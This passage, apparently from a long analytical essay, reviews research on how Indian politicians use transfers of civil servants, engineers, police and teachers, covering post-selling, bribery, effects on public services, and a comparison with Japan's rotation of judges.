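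They also argue that an innocent wish for a new team should produce transfers even when the ruling party stays the same, and they found no significant increase for District Officers in that case. This argument is much weaker. The estimated increase for District Officers without a change of party was 4.9 points, larger than the 3.7 points for IAS officers in general, which they treated as a real effect. The district estimate was not significant because it was less precise. The true increase could be anything from slightly below zero to about 13 points, so the result doesn't rule out an ordinary change of team.

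The difference between friendly and unfriendly districts is harder to explain away, but Iyer and Mani don't know whether the new officers were more loyal than the ones they replaced. A Chief Minister with proper aims might also want a trusted officer in a district where every legislator belongs to the opposition, if only to make sure that the new government's programmes go ahead. The pattern is good evidence that Chief Ministers want control over districts, but it doesn't show how they use it.

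The same figures count against another common explanation of transfers. *Debates on Administrative Reform in India* (Ranganathan 2022) reports that the Hota Committee, a 2004 government review of the civil service, blamed many transfers on local politicians and other interests who press the Chief Minister to move officers. If pressure from the ruling party's legislators caused the burst of transfers under a new Chief Minister, the burst should be largest where the party has the most legislators, but for District Officers it was smallest there. In years without a new Chief Minister, districts with only ruling-party legislators changed officers 3.3 percentage points more often than districts with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Legislators may have more influence over transfers in less senior posts.

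### Whether districts with more political transfers did worse

Iyer and Mani also checked whether these transfers were associated with worse government. They counted a District Officer's transfer as political if it coincided with a change of Chief Minister, and compared districts within the same state.

They found no significant difference in the share of children fully vaccinated by 2001, or in the share of road projects approved in 2000 and 2003 that were complete by June 2007. A 10-point higher chance of a political transfer probably didn't change a district's vaccination rate, which averaged 58%, by more than about 1.5 points. The road estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

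Poverty fell more slowly in districts with more political transfers. Between 1987 and 1999, the share of people in poverty fell by 13 percentage points on average, but by 0.9 percentage points less for every additional 10 percentage points in the chance of a political transfer. The estimate for 1993 to 1999 was similar but not statistically significant.

The estimate for the longer period is weak evidence because it is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient threshold. Iyer and Mani ran five such comparisons. If transfers had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one reaching that threshold would still be about 41%. Something else about a district might also cause both frequent transfers and persistent poverty. Iyer and Mani call the outcome results suggestive rather than conclusive.

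*Meritocracy vs. Bureaucratic Patronage*, the 2024 study comparing postings in Uttar Pradesh and Kerala, found a similar association. As Mehta describes it, states with less stable postings had weaker public services. But these states differ in many other ways, and poor services might lead a government to replace its officers more often.

### How much of the turnover is political?

The extra transfers under new Chief Ministers are a small part of the total. States got a new Chief Minister in about a third of the years in the data, so the extra 5 points in those years average 1.6 points a year overall, or about 3% of transfers. If these were the only political transfers, the other 97% would have other causes.

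The 3% figure is probably too low. The regression measures only how far a new Chief Minister's first year differs from other years, so a punitive transfer in the third year counts towards the normal rate. NDTV attributed at least 18 of Ashok Khemka's transfers to a single Chief Minister, and most of those must have come after the first year. The method also sets aside each officer's own average transfer rate, so a stubborn officer punished by every government would appear only as someone who moves a lot.

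A Chief Minister can also use routine transfers for political ends. About half of all officers move each year. If each officer's chance of moving stays the same from one year to the next, nearly four in five will move at least once in two years. A new Chief Minister could therefore fill most of the important posts with allies without increasing the number of transfers. Averages across all posts may also hide large differences. In districts with no friendly legislators, a new ruling party raised the chance of a new District Officer by 23 percentage points, from about a half to about three-quarters.

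None of this shows that most transfers are political, and the high turnover under British rule suggests that many have other causes. One old reason for moving officials regularly was to stop them from gaining personal influence that might rival the government's. According to Ranganathan, India's first Administrative Reforms Commission described a system that rotated officers every three to four years. In 1969 it called the practice "antiquated" because the government no longer had to be suspicious of its own employees.

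Planned rotation can't explain how often officers are moved. If every officer stayed for exactly three years, a third would have been in their posts for less than a year at any given time. The figure for District Officers in 1936 was two-thirds. Between 1986 and 2006 it was 48–60% for the IAS as a whole, and fewer than 10% of officers had been in their posts for more than three years. An unknown share of this turnover must come from chains of vacancies, in which one retirement moves several officers as each fills the post another has left.

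Iyer and Mani's records end a decade before national rules set a two-year minimum tenure in 2014. The Trivedi Centre for Political Data's *Bureaucrats of India* now lists the names and posting dates of IAS officers from 1951 to 2020, so researchers could repeat the tests over a much longer period and check whether the rule changed anything.

More years of career data would still not measure how much officers fear transfers, so the best available evidence is what they say. In a 2010 government survey that Ranganathan cites, officers described transfers as a means of "coercion and harassment" of honest colleagues, and said they feared that honesty would lead to a string of obscure postings. Their answers suggest that the threat is real to them, although officers have an interest in presenting an unwelcome transfer as a punishment for integrity.

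The Hota Committee, however, reported that some officers cultivate "power brokers" and use questionable means to get good postings. A national commission on the constitution had found in 2002 that frequent transfers tempt officers to collude with politicians, both to avoid bad posts and to gain good ones. These findings are hard to reconcile with Iyer and Mani's statement that officers' requests have very little effect, unless the requests that work go through unofficial channels. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) concluded from research on career records that politicians abuse transfers, but that their relationship with officials is far more complicated than a contest between bad politicians and honest bureaucrats.

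The caste result is consistent with this too. Officers from the Chief Minister's caste may get better posts because the Chief Minister seeks them out, or because they can more easily reach someone who can ask on their behalf. Each officer who gets a post this way displaces the previous holder, who then has a reason to lobby for another post.

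## How do postings come to be sold?

An official who wants a good post needs to offer something to whoever assigns it, and money often works as well as loyalty. Later researchers on this trade often refer to the work of Robert Wade, a political economist who did fieldwork in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, between 1975 and 1982. In papers published in 1982 and 1985, he described how canal engineers collected illicit money from farmers and contractors, and how the politicians who controlled the engineers' transfers took a share.

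### How canal engineers raised money

The Irrigation Department built, ran and maintained nearly all of the state's canals. Executive Engineers were in charge, with Assistant Engineers and Supervisors under them. They had two main sources of illicit income, which Wade calls "from works" and "from the ayacut" (the land a canal irrigates).

Money from works came from the contractors who built and repaired the canals. An official who approves the work and passes the bill can ask for a percentage. The Santhanam Committee, set up by the national government to find ways of preventing corruption, reported in 1964 that contractors for public works departments usually paid 7 to 11%. Officials shared the money in agreed proportions, and contractors who didn't pay had trouble getting their bills settled. Wade also cites a 1979 study of the Kosi canal in Bihar, where contractors gave about 30% of the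 bill to Supervisors and their superiors and 10% to office staff. The contractors kept 10 to 20% as profit, so only 40 to 50% was left for work on the canal.

*The Pattern of Economic Policies in LDCs* (less developed countries), by the economist Landau, quotes Wade on how farmers paid engineers for water. Villages with a vulnerable supply could expect to pay a "fairly standard amount", plus an extra sum that depended on the weather. Engineers could get this money without delivering extra water, by cutting off a village's supply, threatening to cut it off, or just starting a rumour of a shortage. When an Executive Engineer warned that water would be short in the second growing season, farmers were liable to take it as a signal to start bringing bribes.

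Bribes could act as a rough market, since they give irrigation staff a reason to patrol the sluices upstream and push water to the far end of a canal, where it is often most productive but little arrives. Wade found villages that almost certainly got water only because they had paid for it, but he thought there were too few of them to make up for the uncertainty that engineers had an interest in creating. An engineer who could raise plenty of money from contracts, or by threatening villages near the head of the canal, had little need to work hard for villages at the tail. Wade also didn't think it would be enough to stamp out the payments and enforce the official rules, because the rules on which crops farmers could grow where often made no ecological sense.

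### Who else took a share

The engineers passed part of the money to their superiors and to politicians, especially ministers. Wade attributes the politicians' demand for it largely to the cost of elections. People in the area told him that a man needed at least 100,000 rupees, roughly $11,000 at the time, before it was worth thinking about a seat in the state legislature. In the local elections of 1981, a serious candidate for village head in a contested race could expect to spend 30,000 to 50,000 rupees, much of it on buying votes.

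Politicians also needed favours for their supporters, including the contractors who paid for campaigns. Wade describes a circuit in which engineers took money from farmers and the public works budget, politicians took a share, and some of it reached voters as short-term benefits in return for their support. He suggests this may help explain why state politicians kept investing in irrigation, which took more than half of the development budget in some states. A project could take ten years or more to pay off, but the contracts and levies produced money much sooner.

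This arrangement depended on transfers. Politicians could sell a post directly or remove an engineer who was slow to meet their demands for money or to help their contractors. Wade calls the transfer their "basic weapon of control". Ministers might in turn have to pay the Chief Minister for the department they wanted.

Wade found similar practices in other departments, including some with a clean reputation, such as Agriculture. Landau quotes passages in which Wade describes officers bidding for police stations, each of which had a normal price. Labour officers could take money from employers for not enforcing the law, and forestry officers could sell illegal rights to cut timber. Wade wrote that legislators cared about "whether they are getting a satisfactory share of what the officials collect", or whether officials were helping the contractors and voters the legislators depended on.

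### What sets the price of a post

The most that a buyer would pay for a post is roughly

(illicit income per month) × (months the buyer expects to stay) − (compensation for the risk and discomfort of collecting it).

Suppose an engineer expects to hold a post for two years and make 10,000 rupees a month from it after giving superiors their cut, for a total of 240,000 rupees. If the engineer wants at least 40,000 to make up for the risk of getting caught, he or she would pay up to 200,000 for the post. Competition between similar engineers would push the price towards that figure, so most of the profit would go to whoever sells the post.

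An engineer who paid 200,000 rupees for a posting must collect about 8,300 a month to break even in two years. A transfer after one year would leave the engineer about 100,000 rupees short. A buyer who feared this would try to collect faster, and would need about 16,700 a month to recover the price within a year. Insecure postings could therefore make officials more extortionate as well as more obedient.

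Once an engineer has paid for a post, the money is gone, so one who cared only about money would collect as much in bribes as was safe whether the post had cost 200,000 rupees or nothing. The price can still affect how much the engineer collects if they borrowed to pay it or must soon save for the next post. Its largest effect is probably on who gets the job. An engineer who refuses bribes might pay 20,000 rupees for interesting work or a pleasant town, but would be outbid by anyone who planned to take bribes. Selling posts therefore selects the people most willing to extort, even if the seller knows nothing about their characters.

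Selling a post in advance also guarantees the minister's payment regardless of how much the engineer who buys it collects in bribes. To take a share of the bribes instead, the minister would have to know roughly how much that was. The buyer needs some confidence in the minister, who could take back a two-year post after one year and sell it again. But later buyers would then bid for only one year. Police stations had normal prices, which suggests that buyers had a fair idea of what they were getting.

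### Why an honest engineer was a problem

An Executive Engineer who refused to take part would cost many other people money. Contractors who had to do all the work they billed for could not afford to hand over a large part of the bill. Assistant Engineers and Supervisors who had bought their own posts would struggle to recover what they had paid. Superiors and politicians would lose their shares, and a contractor who helped to fund a campaign might lose the expected favours. Farmers who were used to paying for more than their share of water would also be disappointed. Wade concluded that any one engineer faced very strong pressure from several directions to behave corruptly.

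A minister could transfer an honest engineer without accusing the engineer of anything. The Irrigation Department had posts in design and investigation, which offered no contracts to approve and no water to distribute. According to the Bihar study, moving from such a post to one in charge of works involved "huge amounts" of money. The honest engineer could therefore do useful professional work in the design office while someone else paid to take over the canal post.

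### How far Wade's account can be trusted

Wade studied one department in one state, about half a century ago. His payment figures can't come from audited accounts, because nobody keeps such accounts of these payments. Some of the numbers most often useful to his argument, including the percentages from Bihar and the Santhanam report, come from other places and concern contracts rather than the price of posts. He called it "quite plausible" that his account applied to Indian government in general, but didn't claim to have proved it.

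Other studies gave him some support. A separate inquiry in another southern state had found a similar sale of irrigation posts, and the Bihar study described payments for transfers. More recently, Jacoby and Mansuri's *Governing the Commons?* used data on the land and political influence of nearly 250,000 irrigators in Pakistan's Indus Basin. Farmers near the tail of a canal generally get less water than those near its head, and this gap was larger where the farmers at the head had more lobbying power than those at the tail. This fits the claim that influence can redirect canal water on a large scale, but Jacoby and Mansuri didn't study whether engineers bought their posts.

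Direct evidence of sales is scarce because, as *Corruption in India* notes, most corrupt deals happen out of public view and the people involved want to keep them hidden. Later researchers have mostly looked for the traces that such deals should leave in officials' preferences, property and career records.

### Land officials who pay with decisions

An official can also obtain a post in exchange for something other than money. Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur studied this in a working paper on tehsildars, the officials who run land administration in India's subdistricts. A tehsildar keeps land records, issues certificates and handles land disputes. Builders care most about the tehsildar's power over converting farmland to industrial, commercial or residential use. Farmland is relatively cheap, and its value tends to rise sharply once someone may build on it.

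The study covers 509 tehsildars in 173 districts across 33 of India's states and territories, according to ThePrint. This is a small fraction of India's more than 6,000 subdistricts, but it covers far more of the country than Wade could. Tehsildars enter the service by examination. As in the IAS, politicians can transfer them but can't easily dismiss them.

Like other Indian civil servants, tehsildars generally want to work near home or in a town with good amenities. According to Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur, when a developer wants to build on farmland, a politician can threaten to move a tehsildar away from such a post unless the land's conversion goes through. The developer profits from the rise in the land's value and repays the politician with campaign money.

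The engineers in Wade's market bought posts to collect bribes, so a person with no interest in bribes had little reason to buy, but a tehsildar may only want to live near family. Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur argue that the threat of transfer makes even honest officers bend the rules for builders. A government could therefore hire only people who would never take a bribe and still have trouble protecting land decisions.

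The study's evidence is strongest on what officials want, and hence on why a threat would hurt them. It is harder to establish how often politicians make such threats, or how many conversions depend on them. Using satellite data, Agnihotri, Dasgupta and Kapur estimate that about 19,452 square kilometres of rural land became built-up each year between 2015 and 2020. That would be around 0.6% of India's area a year, which gives some idea of how much money is at stake. But the satellite data don't show which conversions a tehsildar approved under pressure and which any tehsildar would have approved, since much of this land was presumably suitable for building.

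### What officers gain from an important post

If officials pay for posts to profit from them, their wealth should rise after they move to good ones. Chaudhary and Yuan tested this for the IAS, whose officers must declare the houses and land they own, in *Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (2021). They digitised more than 31,000 declarations by over 5,100 officers, covering 2012 to 2020, and matched them with the officers' career records. They drew on Iyer and Mani's interviews with officers to measure which ministries are important.

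The study compared how officers' property changed after a move to an important ministry with how it changed over the same period for officers who hadn't made such a move. This removes the effect of anything about an officer that stays fixed, such as family background or lasting political connections. The comparison is valid only if the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the move.

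After a move to an important ministry, the value of an officer's property was 53% higher than it would otherwise have been, and the number of properties was 19% higher. Chaudhary and Yuan estimate that annual growth increased by 10% for value and 4.4% for number. At those rates, differences of this size would take four years or a little more to build up.

The gains were concentrated where one would expect bribes. They came mainly from moves into finance, urban development, and district and land administration, the areas that bribe-payers named most often in Transparency International India surveys. The effect was more than three times as large in states where households reported more bribery. Among officers who moved to a corruption-prone ministry, the number of properties rose 2.7 times as much for those serving in their home state as for those serving elsewhere. Local knowledge and contacts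 would help an officer find people willing to pay bribes and land worth buying.

Chaudhary and Yuan also tested several innocent explanations for the increase. First-home purchases, promotions, pay rises and rising property prices in the new location did not explain it, and it remained when they compared officers with the same job title. Officers who moved to unimportant ministries later owned fewer properties.

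These checks make bribery a good explanation, but they can't rule out everything else that changes with a posting. An officer who becomes close to a new government might get both a better post and a chance to buy land cheaply, and would have got the land even without the post. Declarations also record only what officers choose to admit. Many would put bribes in a relative's name, or keep them in cash or gold, which would make the true gains larger than the measured ones. But officers in prominent posts may declare their property more carefully because they expect more scrutiny, which would make the measured gains too large.

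Even if the whole increase came from bribes, it wouldn't show that anyone had bought a post, because the declarations don't record payments to politicians. They do suggest how much a buyer could afford to pay, and they weaken the idea that officials on fixed salaries have little financial interest in where they serve.

### What politicians gain from controlling transfers

Helms, Pandya and Sekhri studied India's 2005 removal of barriers to foreign ownership in 110 industries. By 2008, new spending by foreign firms had nearly tripled. These firms needed land, infrastructure and permits from district officials, so the officials' decisions became more valuable.

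The first draft of *Bartering Bureaucrats* (Helms, Pandya and Sekhri, 2022) sets out two opposing predictions. Politicians who wanted economic growth would send capable officers to the districts that attracted foreign firms, while those who wanted money would send loyal ones. The paper measures loyalty by how officers entered the IAS. Officers promoted from a state's civil service needed the Chief Minister's nomination and had poorer prospects of further promotion on merit, so they should depend more on politicians for good posts. They also had weaker academic records, with 20% holding first-class degrees compared with 80% of those who entered by examination.

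Turnover rose in districts exposed to foreign investment, and officers promoted from the state services accounted for the rise. Turnover did not clearly change among officers with better degrees and examination ranks. It also did not clearly change among officers who had entered by examination and were serving in their home state, so demand for local knowledge probably wasn't the cause.

Helms, Pandya and Sekhri (2025) found in *Foreign Direct Investment Increases Bureaucratic Corruption* that, after 2005, officers with weaker incentives to resist political pressure became 17 percentage points more likely than others to get a transfer in districts exposed to foreign investment. They also became more likely to serve there as District Officer, the most lucrative district post for an official who takes bribes. If politicians had moved such officers to prevent corruption, one would expect the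 opposite. The transfers were concentrated in districts that had been more corrupt before 2005 and in those whose investment came from relatively corrupt countries.

To find out whether politicians profited, Helms and colleagues compared candidates who narrowly won seats in the state legislature with those who narrowly lost. The two groups should be alike on average, and both would benefit if foreign investment made the whole district richer. The winners' assets grew 24% faster, but only if they belonged to the state's ruling coalition and many of the district's officers were of the kind more open to pressure. The extra wealth was mostly in liquid assets such as cash, and bribes are more likely to be paid in these than in land.

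Surveys of firms were consistent with this. Majority-foreign-owned firms became more likely to report demands for informal payments after 2005, while domestic firms and those with a minority foreign stake reported no change.

This is the broadest evidence in the research on Indian postings, but there are gaps between its parts. Helms and colleagues call the officers "corruption-prone" because of their incentives, but did not observe any of them taking a bribe. Although the close elections make winners and losers comparable, ruling-party winners may still differ from opposition winners in other respects. For example, a legislator in the ruling coalition may also influence contracts and licences, and could have profited from those. The growth in foreign investment was concentrated in six states, so some other change in those states after 2005 could explain part of the pattern.

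It is also unclear how much control individual legislators have over IAS transfers. The Chief Minister decides where these officers serve, and Iyer and Mani found that in ordinary years, districts with many ruling-party legislators changed District Officers only slightly more often than other districts. Legislators might still influence which officer comes next without increasing the number of moves. Or they might only share in what officers collect after the Chief Minister appoints them.

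### The right to assign posts as an asset

The payments Wade describes came originally from farmers and contractors, but politicians also paid for the right to assign posts. A minister who paid the Chief Minister for the irrigation department was buying, among other things, the chance to sell its posts to engineers. The right to assign posts is worth more when officials control more valuable decisions and are easier to transfer. Politicians can also use it to obtain favours instead of cash. For example, a politician with power over a tehsildar's posting can wait until a developer needs land converted, then use that power to secure the conversion.

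A minister with the right to transfer officials has a financial reason to oppose rules that would make postings secure or reduce officials' discretion. But taking this right away from ministers would not necessarily end the sale of postings. In irrigation, senior engineers could sell the posts themselves if they decided who ran each canal. Wade warned that simply keeping politicians out of irrigation would in many cases expose farmers to even worse extortion by the engineers.

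## Do political transfers harm public services, or can they serve voters?

Directing officials is part of what voters elect politicians to do. A party that wins by promising rural roads has to get engineers and district officers to build them, even though those officials made no promise to voters. If a state government couldn't even transfer its IAS officers, one who disliked the programme could ignore it for years, and voters could punish only the politicians who had failed to get it carried out. A new government also has a fair reason to choose who fills key posts, since the current holders may be attached to policies that voters have just rejected.

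This argument assumes that elected politicians are the ones using the power. In May 2026, Kerala's new government moved 15 IAS officers, including six district collectors. The Chief Secretary, a career official, issued the order after reportedly telling the Chief Minister about it by phone, according to Kerala Kaumudi's *Government may freeze IAS reshuffle after ministers object* (2026). Several ministers complained that nobody had told them, and the government considered freezing the order. The Revenue Minister was among those left out, according to The South First's *First major IAS reshuffle by Kerala's UDF government triggers internal row* (2026).

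Even when an elected leader does choose, a transfer can affect services in several ways at once. The district loses someone who knows it, and the newcomer needs time to learn the job. A newcomer picked for loyalty may also be less capable. Officials who know the government can move them will pay more attention to its wishes, which may be good or bad for the public. Most studies measure some mixture of these effects.

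### Officials who answer to one politician or several

India's rural employment scheme, the largest employment programme in the world, pays villagers to work on public projects. A Block Development Officer often runs the scheme in each block, a subdivision of a district. Some blocks lie within one state legislator's constituency, while others straddle two or more. Gulzar and Pasquale (2016), in *Politicians, Bureaucrats, and Development*, used this difference to test whether officials perform better under one politician or several.

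Gulzar and Pasquale matched the scheme's records to 465,214 villages in 3,384 undivided blocks and 2,076 split ones, and compared villages within the same constituency. In a stricter version, they kept only villages within 25 kilometres of the border between a split block and an undivided one. Depending on the method, villagers in split blocks got roughly 7 to 12% fewer days of work. They estimate the loss at about $2,400 in wages for a group of villages with about 2,200 people of working age, or just over a dollar each.

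The result is less solid than the size of the dataset suggests. Using days worked rather than percentages, the simple comparison found a gap of only 170 days on an average of about 12,800, which could be due to chance. The border comparison found a gap of 837 days, or about 6%. Officers don't seem to have been avoiding split blocks, at least in Kerala, where these blocks made up 73% of the sample and 72% of the postings officers asked for.

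The most likely explanation is that a legislator who shares an official with other legislators gets only part of the credit for the official's work, and so has less reason to push the official to perform well. Consistent with this, the gap was smaller where politicians could claim credit for improvements. Gulzar and Pasquale conclude that governments should give politicians an electoral stake in good results instead of "firewalling" programmes from them.

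That advice goes further than the evidence. Every official in the study answered to at least one politician, so it can't show how the scheme would run without political influence. It also compared how many politicians officials answered to, not those politicians' power to transfer anyone. By contrast, *Political Power-Sharing, Firm Entry, and Economic Growth* (Dutta, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022), another study of overlapping boundaries, found that areas with more politicians had more new firms, lower unemployment and more economic activity. Both results could be right. Politicians who share the credit for a jobs scheme may leave the work of running it to each other. A new firm may mostly need nobody to obstruct it, and a politician who demands money from it has less power if the firm can turn to a rival.

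### Officials who expect a politician to stay in office

Nath (2015), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, came closer to testing the power over postings. Each member of India's national parliament gets 20 million rupees a year, about $500,000, for local works such as roads and water supplies. The member picks the projects, but the District Officer must approve each one after engineers inspect the site. Official guidelines allowed 45 days for approval, but the average was 73. Nath matched projects from 392 constituencies between 1999 and 2009 with the officers who approved them.

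In December 2007, a commission that was redrawing constituencies announced which seats it would reserve for candidates from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups. The changes left some sitting members with no realistic chance of winning again. Officers then took about ten days longer to approve those members' projects than they otherwise would have, an increase of 13%. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but when Nath repeated the test as if the announcement had come two years earlier, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

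Officers might have slowed down because the outgoing members stopped pressing them, or because those members could no longer help their careers. Safe seats help separate these explanations, because a member with a safe seat has less need to impress voters but more time to reward an officer. Where the same party had won the previous four elections, officers approved projects about nine days faster. This held when Nath compared the same officer's work for different members, so better officers in safe seats don't fully explain the difference.

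The timing of promotion reviews also fits this explanation. Officers whose review would come after the next election were about 14 days quicker for members in safe seats, who would probably still be in office to help them, than for members in competitive seats. Officers due for review before the election were equally quick for both groups.

Nath's findings are good evidence that officials work harder for politicians who may affect their future, but weaker evidence of how politicians get them to do so. The Chief Minister controls District Officers' postings, and Nath inferred that members of parliament have some influence over them but did not observe it. A quick approval is also not always a good one, since the officer is supposed to check that a project is technically and financially sound. Nath found that approvals were faster for roads, water, health and irrigation alike, which makes it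 less likely that politicians and officers were rushing through a few lucrative types of project. But the officers might have been checking all projects less carefully.

Influence over officials can also serve contractors or favoured villages. *Building connections* (Lehne, Shapiro and Vanden Eynde, 2017) documented political corruption in a large rural road programme, although politicians had no official role in awarding its contracts. Junior officials in Rajasthan repeatedly told Dasgupta (2016), during two months of fieldwork, that political networks helped determine which projects in the employment scheme got approval. One village leader described how he "juggles" the local legislator, the block official and the District Officer. Villages whose leaders manage these relationships badly presumably get less work, however much their people need it.

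### When Rajasthan froze police transfers

The Rajasthan police tested the effect of freezing transfers. In 2005 the force's chief asked researchers to help find reforms that would make the force more effective and improve its reputation. Senior officers included a transfer freeze among the reforms because they thought officers who expected to move soon had little reason to get to know an area or win its trust. Earlier reports had also accused politicians of imposing many transfers for partisan or corrupt reasons.

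*Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in 162 police stations serving almost 8 million people. A computer picked 125 stations at random for a freeze on transfers, which was to last at least two years, with exceptions for documented misconduct. In 40 of these stations, the only other change was training for some of the staff. The rest also got civilian observers, a rota of duties with a weekly day off, or both.

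The freeze only partly held. Over about eighteen months, 32% of officers at the comparison stations left, compared with 21% at the stations with the freeze. Headquarters had to approve every transfer, but politicians and people within the force pressed it to move particular officers, and it sometimes gave in. The experiment therefore shows the effect of reducing turnover by about a third.

To see how the police treated the public, the researchers sent surveyors to report invented crimes, such as the theft of a phone. The freeze on its own didn't make officers more willing to register a case, and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about four percentage points. The surveyors didn't find the police any more polite either.

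Real victims were more positive. At the end of the study, the share satisfied with how the police had handled their case was 14 percentage points higher in stations with only the freeze than in the comparison stations. The gain was 28 points after allowing for how satisfied victims had been before the freeze. Both effects are large, since fewer than 30% of victims were satisfied without the freeze. However, the samples were small (269 victims for the first estimate and 571 for the second), and the first estimate could be due to chance. People in these areas also became less afraid of the police, perhaps because they saw the same officers for longer.

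Most of the gain in satisfaction disappeared in stations that combined the freeze on transfers with other reforms, which is odd if stability was helping. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that rotating officers between duties stopped them from getting attached to one neighbourhood. But the rota barely changed how long constables spent on each duty, so this can't explain much of the difference. Banerjee and colleagues count the freeze among the reforms that were badly implemented and didn't work. That seems a little harsh given the results for victims, but the freeze clearly didn't transform the service.

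The other reforms lend some support to the democratic case, because they show how easily officials can ignore their superiors. On paper, 84% of the stations told to give constables rotating days off did so. By the researchers' last visit, constables there had gone an average of 32 days since their last day off, slightly longer than constables elsewhere. The civilian observers were present only about 10% of the times they were supposed to be. Both reforms reduced the station chiefs' authority, and the chiefs let them lapse even though the force's leaders supported them. Every station with these reforms also had the transfer freeze, so nobody knows whether the chiefs would have been more obedient if headquarters had been free to move them.

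The freeze is also weak evidence about political motives, because it covered every administrative transfer, whether a politician or a police manager wanted it. In a second experiment, Banerjee and colleagues used transfers as a reward. Officers from the reserve barracks who ran drunk-driving checkpoints well could earn a move to a desirable police station, and this had very large effects on their performance. As with the tax inspectors in Punjab, the power to assign posts improved a public service when the people in charge tied it to a public goal.

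### What happens to pupils when teachers move

The evidence that turnover is harmful is stronger for schools. In *Teachers, Electoral Cycles, and Learning in India*, Fagernäs and Pelkonen (2020) used records from schools across the country to study what happens after state elections. States vote at different times, on a schedule set in advance, which makes it easier to separate the effects of elections from national trends. After an election, many more teachers changed schools, and states hired somewhat more new ones. Pupils' test scores were up to 0.15 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th.

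Private-school pupils' scores hardly changed, according to a summary by UNU-WIDER, a United Nations research institute. This makes it unlikely that elections disrupt learning for all children. The losses were also larger in districts where teachers were more likely to move after an election. Fagernäs and Pelkonen say that only part of the reorganisation was related to a change of political control. Some of the rest may have been routine moves that states had put off until after the election.

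But elections also affect how hard teachers work. *Electoral Incentives and Educational Outcomes* (2025) found that teachers work harder when the government wants good exam results, because it controls their transfers and postings. More lenient marking and easier exams did not explain the improvement. The effect was stronger in the final year of school, probably because those pupils are old enough to vote. *Absence Electoral Cycles and Teacher Absenteeism in India* similarly argues that politicians hold officials to account around elections and give them considerable leeway at other times.

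Part of the drop in scores after elections could therefore occur because teachers work harder before the vote and then ease off. Scores fell more where more teachers moved, which suggests that transfers matter too. But those could also be the districts where politicians have the most influence over teachers, and where effort falls most after the vote.

Beteille, in a paper for the *SAI Education Seminar*, argues that politicians try to control teachers individually by handing out transfers as patronage. In Beteille's view, teachers are powerful enough as a group to threaten a politician's re-election, which deters politicians from adopting strict performance rules. On this account, a minister may have considerable power over where a teacher works without using it to improve the teacher's attendance.

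### Which effects are harmful

The strongest case is against frequent turnover. Pupils learned less after elections, especially where more teachers moved, and crime victims in Rajasthan seem to have been happier when officers stayed longer. Neither result is conclusive, and the police experiment did not find that officers became more likely to register crimes. But people who keep changing jobs have less time to learn them, no matter who moves them or why. A routine transfer in the middle of the school year could disrupt a class as much as a punitive one.

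Iyer and Mani's model predicts that choosing loyalists harms public services. This is plausible, but researchers haven't isolated the effect. A study would have to compare services under a loyalist with services under the person who would otherwise have had the job, and neither Iyer and Mani nor Helms and colleagues did so. Iyer and Mani found that poverty fell more slowly in districts with more political transfers, but this result combines the effects of the new officers' quality and the disruption of replacing the old ones.

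Political direction seems to have helped public services when voters could see the result and knew which politician to credit. The local works that Nath studied carry a plaque with the member of parliament's name, the cost and how long the work took, so a delay is embarrassing. But voters can't easily see why a contractor won a road contract or why a tehsildar let a developer build on farmland, and the people who benefit can repay the politician privately. The power to transfer officials makes them more responsive to politicians in both cases, so whether it serves the public depends largely on what the politician has to gain.

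A government could reduce turnover without giving up political direction by choosing who fills a vacancy and then leaving that person in place for several years. Officials would still have a reason to listen to ministers, who would choose their next post, but they would also have time to learn their current job. Stopping a government from picking loyalists would be harder, because the freedom that allows this also lets it pick people who will carry out the programme that voters supported.

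## Do governments outside India use transfers in the same way?

Politicians in Kenya, Ghana and the United States have also used transfers to secure elections, get officials' help with corrupt contracts and make officials resign. Indian politicians move officers at irregular intervals, and the law does little to stop them. Japan's judges have stronger legal protection, move on a regular schedule and get their postings from other judges instead of ministers. If postings can be a means of political control even there, the problem isn't limited to systems with rules like India's.

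### How Japan rotates its judges

Haley (2003), in *The Japanese Judiciary*, describes a service of 1,393 career judges and 621 assistant judges. Most join in their mid to late twenties, after a highly competitive examination and two years at the courts' own training institute. The cabinet appoints them to ten-year terms from a list that the Supreme Court supplies, and reappointment is routine.

Japanese judges move to a new post about every three years, often in a distant part of the country. The career judges who run the General Secretariat, the Supreme Court's administrative office, decide where they go. *The Case for Managed Judges* (2005), by the law professor Ramseyer and the economist Rasmusen, describes one moderately successful judge. He began in Okayama, then moved to Tokyo, Niigata and Tokyo again before he reached his home city of Fukuoka at 42.

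Officially, the rotation exists to train young judges, prevent corruption and make provincial courts as good as Tokyo's. But most judges want to work in a big city, preferably Tokyo, and they value administrative jobs far above a post in a small branch office. The Secretariat also decides how quickly judges move up the pay scale. Japan's constitution forbids cuts in a judge's pay but doesn't guarantee rises.

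Article 48 of the 1947 Court Act bars transferring judges against their will, but this protection is weakened because judges serve ten-year terms and then need reappointment. Haley knows of only two judges whom the Secretariat ever left off the list for reappointment, and one of them had refused a routine transfer for family reasons.

The other was Yasuaki Miyamoto, an assistant judge who belonged to the Young Jurists League, a group whose members ranged from progressives to the radical left. About 230 younger judges had joined it by 1971, when the Secretariat left Miyamoto's name off the list without giving a reason. It let other League judges stay but gave some of them minor posts in remote places, and some of those judges resigned. Haley writes that nobody doubts senior judges did this because they feared the League's influence. Scholars disagree about whether the senior judges were also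 acting for the governing party.

### Did judges pay for ruling against the governing party?

The conservative Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed Japan without a break from 1955 to 1993. Its prime ministers chose the Supreme Court's justices, and the justices supervised the Secretariat. The party could therefore have influenced postings without contacting a single lower-court judge. Ramseyer and Rasmusen (2001), in *Why Are Japanese Judges So Conservative in Politically Charged Cases?*, tested this with a published directory of judges' postings. Their main regression had this form:

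quality of later posts = constant + b × (how the judge ruled) + other factors.

They measured quality by the share of the next ten years that a judge spent in prestigious posts and the share spent in branch offices. The other factors included the judge's seniority, university, failed attempts at the entrance examination, number of published opinions, and posts in the ten years before the ruling. Controlling for earlier posts matters most because it lets them test whether a judge's career got worse after a ruling, and not just whether judges with poor careers made unpopular rulings.

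| Test | Judges studied | Judges on the "wrong" side | What happened to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
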